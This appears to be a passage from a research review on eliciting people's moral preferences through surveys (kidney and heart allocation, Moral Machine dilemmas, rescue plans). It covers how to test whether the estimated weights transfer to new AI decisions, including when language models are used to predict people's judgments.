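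Infante and colleagues object that when choices contradict each other, we can rarely tell which one is the mistake. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who already owned a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while those choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational for the value to depend on whether they already owned the mug, but we can't tell whether the first figure is too high or the second too low. Similarly, in Wiegmann and Meyer's experiment, question order affected answers about pushing a man off a bridge. We can be confident that question order is a bad reason to push him, but we still don't know which order produced the better answer.

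Their deeper objection is that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside an ordinary human mind. They ask the reader to imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. If Joe is more likely to choose cream cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter, SuperReasoner might be too. His intelligence would help him compare prices and calories, but it wouldn't help him work out how much he ought to want cake, so there may be no fixed preference for the analyst to recover.

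They do accept that some mistakes are clear. If energy companies sell the same product and a customer picks a more expensive tariff because the prices are complicated, the customer has made an error, since we can rank the tariffs by cost without asking what the customer feels. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification more generally. It argues that the method can appeal to structural rationality, roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, without assuming that anyone has a rational agent inside them, though it also discusses two remaining challenges. This makes purification more plausible as a way of finding conflicts among a person's attitudes, but the person can often resolve a conflict in more than one way.

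### Ignored attributes

The same question arises when respondents ignore an attribute. Suppose a survey about kidney patients includes race and the chance of surviving the operation. Eighty per cent of respondents ignore race on principle, and the other 20 per cent favour white patients with a weight of 0.5. Half of respondents give survival a weight of 1 per ten percentage points, and the other half skip it because the table is long.

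| Attribute | Average weight | Weight among those who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Race (white) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Survival, per ten points | 0.5 | 1.0 |

An analyst who assumes that people ignored attributes only to save effort would use the last column for everyone. For survival, this recovers what people would have chosen if they had read the whole table. For race, it applies the weight of a prejudiced minority to people who refused to use race at all. Keeping the average weight isn't safe either, because a machine that always picks the patient with the highest total would favour white patients whenever the other attributes were equal, even though four-fifths of respondents objected.

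If a respondent wants each kidney to save a life, ignoring survival is a mistake by the respondent's own standard, like picking the expensive tariff. But some people may ignore survival on principle, because they think a patient with a poor outlook has an equal claim to treatment. To distinguish them from people who stopped reading, a researcher would have to ask for their reasons, and could also check whether they object when they learn that a machine will use survival.

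Even knowing a respondent's reasons doesn't settle whether to follow their answer. Someone might sincerely say they attended to race because they think it should count. A hospital that refused to follow this answer would be applying a moral standard that the respondent rejects, rather than correcting a lapse of attention.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from problems like these that developers should stop treating preferences as what an AI system should satisfy. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a single score for each outcome loses those reasons. Using such a score also assumes that people can trade every value against every other, but some values may have no common measure. And since preferences change over time and between contexts, telling a machine to follow them doesn't specify which ones.

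They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A system that allocates kidneys might then have a rule against using race, whatever weight survey respondents gave it on average. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of a hospital where nurses learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors may concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. Pooling their preferences could hide a difference that comes from their jobs. But Li warns that negotiation favours communities with the means to organise and express their values, so it could worsen existing inequalities.

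The best defence of using preferences is that they are evidence of well-being. As Infante and colleagues describe his view, Hausman thinks preferences are usually a good guide to well-being because people tend to have reasonable beliefs about what will benefit them. But he denies that satisfying someone's preferences is the same as making their life go well. Analysts should therefore use preferences by default, but distrust them where there are known flaws such as inattention or excessive optimism.

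A designer could treat moral choices in the same way, as evidence about which rules people would accept after reflection. The designer could then reject the weight on race without discarding the rest of the survey. This approach would also help with the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour. A committee might agree that an allocation system should consider both survival and waiting time, but it would still have to decide how many years of waiting outweigh a ten-point difference in survival. Asking people to choose between patients is a practical way to find out what they think about that trade-off.

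Hausman's argument is weaker for moral choices than for private ones, however, because it relies on people knowing what is good for themselves. A doctor therefore has some reason to trust a patient's choices about the patient's own treatment, but a hospital has much less reason to trust the respondents in Freedman and colleagues' study about which strangers should get a kidney. The hospital would need some other reason to listen to them, for example that they might need a kidney themselves one day and would have to live with the rule.

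## How can transfer to a new AI decision be tested?

Researchers usually test a model of moral choice by setting aside some of the survey's questions and checking how many of the answers the model predicts. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the questions set aside have the same attributes, levels and number of options as the rest.

### Why held-out questions are not enough

*Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked 89 Dutch students what a self-driving car should do in 24 situations. Each question offered two actions and the option of keeping things as they were. Six attributes described the actions, including physical harm, legality and whether a victim had already had the chance of a full life. The researchers divided the answers into five parts, estimated a logit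 model's weights from four, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. On average, the model predicted 63.8 per cent of the answers correctly.

This test could not reveal a gap in the questions. Physical harm had four levels, from no harm to death, but every question used either the two mildest or the two most severe, so no respondent compared an action that slightly injures a law-abiding pedestrian with one that kills a jaywalker. Gros and colleagues separated the levels because they expected that people would otherwise always avoid severe harm and pay little attention to anything else. If the model gives every step up the scale the same weight, that is an assumption about how people would make such a choice. All five parts of the data had the same gap, so accuracy on the fifth could not show whether the assumption was right. Gros and colleagues recommend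 checking such models against real behaviour or realistic simulations.

A good average can also hide a failure on one kind of question. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their logit model had a weight for each type of character, a penalty for swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. They tested it on dilemmas left out of its training data, and it predicted 75.6 per cent of choices correctly. That is close to the limit, because always predicting the most common answer to each dilemma would get only 80.4 per cent right.

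Yet the model failed badly when the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. In five such dilemmas, it predicted that 64 to 75 per cent of people would let the person die, but only 20 to 37 per cent did. A car that followed the model would kill the person in all five. The error arose because the model's penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving together outweighed the extra value it gave a person over an animal.

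### What a test of transfer holds out

A test of transfer leaves out something that will be new in the AI system's decisions.

| Held out | Example | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of option | Estimate weights without compromises, then predict choices that include one | The new option has a merit or fault that the attributes leave out |
| Part of an attribute's range | Estimate weights from patients under 50, then predict choices about 70-year-olds | A year of age matters more or less among older patients |
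| A scenario | Estimate weights from car accidents, then predict choices between rescue plans | The weights depend on the story |
| A population | Estimate weights from students, then predict patients' choices | The groups differ in priorities, attention or scale |

Suppose a city wants software to choose between rescue plans after an earthquake. Its existing survey showed two plans at a time, with at most 50 people in danger. The software will choose among five plans, with up to 500 people in danger. The city could test the old weights as follows:

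1. Write new questions with five plans and up to 500 people in danger. Use the old weights to predict the answers, and record the predictions and the pass mark before anyone responds.
2. Recruit residents and randomly give half of them the old kind of question and half the new kind. Have them rank the plans, so that near-duplicates do not split the vote.
3. Repeat a few questions, to estimate the highest accuracy that any model could reach.
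4. Estimate a local model from some of the new answers. Compare its predictions for the remaining answers with those of the old weights.
5. For each kind of question, count how often a clear majority ranks another plan above the one the software would choose.

The transfer index from transport research can summarise the fourth step. It is 1 when the old weights predict as well as the local ones. Suppose the log-likelihood of the remaining answers is −1,000 for a crude model that uses only the popularity of each kind of plan, and −800 for the local model. If it is −840 for the old weights, the index is 0.8. If it is −1,020, the index is −0.1, and the old weights predict the new choices worse than the crude model does.

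An index of zero or below should count as failure. The city also needs a limit on disagreement for each kind of question, as the model of Moral Machine choices shows. It might reject the weights if, for any kind, more than one question in twenty has a majority of at least 60 per cent disagreeing with the software. These numbers are a matter of judgment, and a city might reasonably be stricter when more lives are at stake.

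If the old weights fail for both halves of the residents, the likely cause is that the residents differ from the original respondents. If the weights fail only for the new questions, the city can look for the smallest correction that works. If multiplying all the weights by the same number restores the predictions, only the scale has changed, and software that picks the highest value needs no correction. If adding a constant for a new kind of plan is enough, the attributes leave out something about that plan, as they did for walking to the BART railway. If neither works, people's priorities or attention have changed, and the city needs new weights.

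### Finding what a simple model misses

To find out what a model has missed, researchers usually look at the questions it predicts worst. In a very large dataset, many of these are odd results. In the dilemma with the largest error in Agrawal and colleagues' data, 99.4 per cent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent did so.

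Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with a neural network trained on the same decisions. The network makes few assumptions about how people decide, and with enough data its predictions can be closer to people's real tendencies than the recorded percentages are. Write $f$ for the real tendency, $g$ for the simple model's prediction and $y$ for the recorded result, which is $f$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

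$$E\big[(y-g)^2\big] = E\big[(f-g)^2\big] + \sigma^2.$$

Comparing $g$ with the network's prediction instead of with $y$ removes the noise but adds the network's errors. This comparison is better once those errors are small enough, which takes a lot of data. With small samples, the network predicted worse than the simple models.

Over four rounds, the researchers added rules to the logit model wherever comparison with the network revealed a gap, such as rules for saving humans before animals and the young before the old. The final model matched the network's accuracy of 76.8 per cent, and every weight in it was still readable. But the preference for humans over animals did not extend to criminals. Adding it caused the model to make mistakes about them, so the researchers had to treat choices between criminals and animals separately.

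They then tested three of the patterns in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 paid participants. When the choice was between a human and a dog, participants saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other humans. Participants also penalized a group of children less for crossing illegally when no adult was with them, although one of the four predicted differences was not significant. As predicted, when the crossing had no signal and the car was heading for a man instead of a woman, or a large person instead of an athlete, participants treated that person almost like someone crossing illegally.

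This is useful evidence of transfer between populations, since the original data came from people who chose to visit a website. However, the setting hardly changed, because the new participants saw the same kind of picture and again chose between two groups. The method also finds only patterns in the data, so a network trained on Moral Machine data cannot show how people would react to a third option.

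### Checking a method on an artificial population

Nobody knows people's true moral weights, so researchers cannot check estimates against them. Nowak (2026) therefore tested AllotNet, a model of how people would share out humanitarian aid, on an artificial population with known weights. The model treats each person's weights on seven criteria as a mixture of eight sets, and the mixture depends on facts such as the person's language and country. Nowak set the weights of eight moral types, used them to generate about 98 million choices, and fitted the model without giving it those weights.

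The model recovered the exact ranking of the seven criteria. About 84 per cent of sessions fell into a group whose most common moral type was their own. The model also found both cultural differences that Nowak had built into the data, though it overestimated one. It predicted only 71 per cent of individual choices, mainly because Nowak had added noise to the artificial people's choices.

If the model had failed, Nowak would have known that it was unfit for real data. Its success shows that the software works and that this much data can reveal weights of this kind, but not that real people have such weights. The artificial people added up weighted criteria, as the model assumes, and they came in eight types, the same number as the model's sets of weights. Nowak acknowledges this, and expects the real study to produce only several thousand comparisons for each subgroup. Nowak says an established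 mixed logit method may work better at that size. AllotNet has not been trained on any real moral choices.

A harder test would simulate people who choose in ways the model does not assume. Some could ignore a criterion, follow a threshold or treat two options as the same. Cousins and colleagues did something similar when they tested their learned curves on artificial decision-makers that followed rules from interviews. If the model still recovers the weights, a designer has more reason to trust it with people whose rules are unknown.

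AllotNet is also an example of failure outside the range of the training data. A separate part of the system predicts how much a payment will improve a household's diet. Nowak trained it on payments covering 50, 80 or 100 per cent of what a household lacked, then used it on payments covering 23 to 34 per cent. It ranked the effects of different payments well but greatly overestimated the effects of small ones. On a standard food score, it predicted gains of 111 to 170 points per thousand dollars for four of five datasets. After Nowak retrained it on a wider range of payments, the predictions fell to between 46 and 133. Checking only the ranking would have missed this error, which matters whenever a system weighs one benefit against another.

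### Asking about the results of a policy

Another approach is to make the survey more like the decision, so that there is less to transfer. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people to compare the results of whole policies instead of individual patients. Each question showed two policies' results on six measures:

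- years of life gained per donated heart
- one-year survival among patients who don't receive a transplant
- the share of waiting patients who receive a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance each heart travels

This lets people express a view about the pattern of decisions, such as wanting disadvantaged patients to receive a fair share of hearts. Flanigan and Si showed that questions about two patients can miss such views. But the model still assumes a constant weight on each measure. The researchers proved that the information needed to find the best policy for people with arbitrary preferences could grow exponentially with the number of measures.

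Twenty-six people from academic communities each answered about 40 questions, which an algorithm chose based on their earlier answers. On average, they gave the largest weights to years of life (0.37) and survival on the waiting list (0.28). Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to design a policy, which they trained on data from January to March 2019 and tested in a simulation of the following nine months.

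| Result in the simulation | Current US policy | Most life years first | New policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities (%) | 58.8 | 60.8 | 66.2 | 67.3 |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients (%) | 58.5 | 56.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| Miles per donor | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score using the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

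The new policy achieved 95 per cent of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current policy. But giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years achieved 92 per cent, so about nine-tenths of the improvement required no survey. The survey mainly raised transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups, with almost no loss in years of life.

The scores don't test the weights, because the researchers used the same weights to design the policy and to judge it. They tested the weights by asking each person ten more random questions of the same kind as before. The model predicted 76 per cent of these answers, or 80 per cent excluding those "too close to call". The survey also included outcomes far from those of real policies. One question compared survival rates of 53.5 and 67.4 per cent among patients without a transplant, whereas all four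 policies in the simulation had rates of about 87 per cent. Applying the weights to these policies assumes that a percentage point matters as much near 90 as near 60.

In a stronger test, researchers would show a new group of people the actual results of the current and new policies and ask which they prefer. If most chose the current policy, the weights would not have served their purpose.

### Letting a language model extend people's judgments

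A designer might use a language model to generate judgments about attributes that no survey covered. Dickerson and colleagues found that the choices of models released in 2024 and 2025 often matched most people's when two kidney patients differed only in age or only in drinking. When patients differed in several ways, most models prioritized light drinking over youth, while people generally did the opposite. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of age or health. Agreement on simple cases therefore poorly predicted how the models would make trade-offs.

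Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on the first 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's last 10. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-14B, from 58 to 77 per cent. A decision tree, a much simpler method with no language training, reached 78 per cent.

Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models even more information: each person's earlier answers and written explanations. The weighted sum correctly predicted 82 per cent of 130 further answers from 13 people. The best language model, GPT-6 Luna, correctly predicted 73 per cent without the person's estimated weights and 79 per cent with them. The difference between 79 and 82 per cent is only four answers, so this is weak evidence that the weighted sum is better.

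Neither study tested whether a language model can extend people's judgments to a new attribute, which is what would make it worth using. All the test questions had familiar attributes, which suits a decision tree or a weighted sum. To test extension, researchers could leave one attribute, such as having dependents, out of both the survey and the explanations, then ask the language model to predict the same people's choices when that attribute appears. A weighted sum has no weight for the new attribute, so the language model would only have to predict better than a model that ignores it. If it did not, its output about the new attribute would reflect the language model and not an extension of people's judgments.

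### A machine instead of a person

Surveys rarely vary who makes the decision, but *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021) did so in several countries. Respondents saw a driver who had already chosen to hit one group of people and spare another, and rated the choice from one to five stars. The researchers randomly told some respondents that the driver was human and others that it was an AI system. On average, the two groups gave the same decisions similar ratings.

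When Caro-Burnett and Kaneko asked directly whether such drivers should be allowed to make ethical decisions, people were less accepting of AI. The researchers think people answering the direct question also considered what society thinks, since answers changed when the wording told them to give only their own view.

This suggests that judgments about whom to spare may carry over from human drivers to machines even when people dislike letting the machine decide. But the weights could differ even if the average ratings are similar. For example, people could judge a machine more harshly for hitting a child and less harshly for hitting an old person, and the differences would cancel out. Careless answers may also have hidden a difference. In three check questions, the driver hit three people to spare one or two of the same age group. The researchers expected participants to disapprove, but only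 about 65 per cent did. In early interviews, some people admitted that they had misunderstood the task or answered untruthfully.

The way a government introduces AI drivers may matter too. In a second experiment, some respondents first voted in a fictional referendum on AI drivers or read that the government had approved them. On average, these introductions raised ratings of the AI's decisions in Japan and the United States and lowered them in Bolivia and India. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko link this pattern to the quality of political institutions, although the four countries also differ in many other ways.

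People's feelings may also depend on who decides. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants generally reported weaker negative emotions and more sympathy when a human driver made the decision. A survey about human drivers could therefore predict which outcome people prefer from a machine but underestimate how upset they will be by its decision.

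### Risks instead of certain outcomes

A survey in which every outcome is certain cannot show how people weigh risks. Suppose that one person values a plan by the number of lives it could save, $n$, times the probability of success, $p$, and another uses the square of the probability:

$$V_1 = np, \qquad V_2 = np^2.$$

When $p = 1$, the two formulas are identical, so both people give the same answers to every question. They choose differently between a plan that will certainly save 8 people and one with a 50 per cent chance of saving 20. The first person values the risky plan at 10 and chooses it, while the second values it at 5 and chooses the certain one.

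People may also care how a risk is divided. If one person faces certain death, or 100 people each face a 1 per cent risk of death, the expected number of deaths is one. A model that adds up expected deaths treats the two cases as equal, but someone who thinks nobody should bear a large risk for others would not.

Outcomes were always certain in the Moral Machine, and the main rescue plans in Hao and Lewis's study were always risky, so neither can show how much risk changes the weights people put on age or responsibility. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to see the same choice with either certain or risky outcomes, keeping the expected number of deaths equal. If the weights differed between the two groups, a car could not safely use weights estimated from choices about certain deaths to divide risks among road users.

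### How far a forecast depends on its assumptions

Before running any test, a designer can calculate how much a forecast depends on its assumptions. In the choice between sending a rescue team to a school or a hospital, 60 per cent of people chose the school. Suppose both plans would save the same number of people, but those at the school are children. Three things might then be different when software uses the result:

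- The list includes a near-duplicate of the school plan. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), this doubles the odds of choosing the school.
- In the survey, 40 per cent of people overlooked the victims' ages and split evenly. The other 60 per cent chose the school by two to one, which gives $0.6 \times 0.67 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ overall. In the new setting, everyone notices the ages.
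- The scale doubles, perhaps because people think harder. This squares the odds.

The table shows the forecast percentage choosing the school. The row for scale alone assumes that everyone had already noticed the ages.

| Other changes | One school plan (%) | Near-duplicate added, assuming IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 75 |
| Everyone notices the ages | 67 | 80 |
| The scale doubles | 69 | 82 |
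| Both | 80 | 89 |

The near-duplicate has the largest single effect, at 15 percentage points. If people see the two school plans as the same, the effect is purely a forecasting error, and the first column still applies. IIA is therefore the most important assumption in this example for software that reports public support or chooses in proportion to it. It is also the easiest to correct, by grouping the duplicates.

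For software that picks the plan with the highest value, the assumption about attention matters most. The school wins in every row of the table, but that depends on which plan the ages favour. Suppose instead that the school plan would save more people and the children are at the hospital. The 40 per cent who overlook the ages choose the school nine times in ten, and the 60 per cent who notice them choose it four times in ten. The survey result is again 60 per cent for the school. If everyone notices the ages, support for the school falls to 40 per cent and the hospital wins. Doubling the scale as well would lower support to 31 per cent, but changing the scale alone could not have reversed the result.
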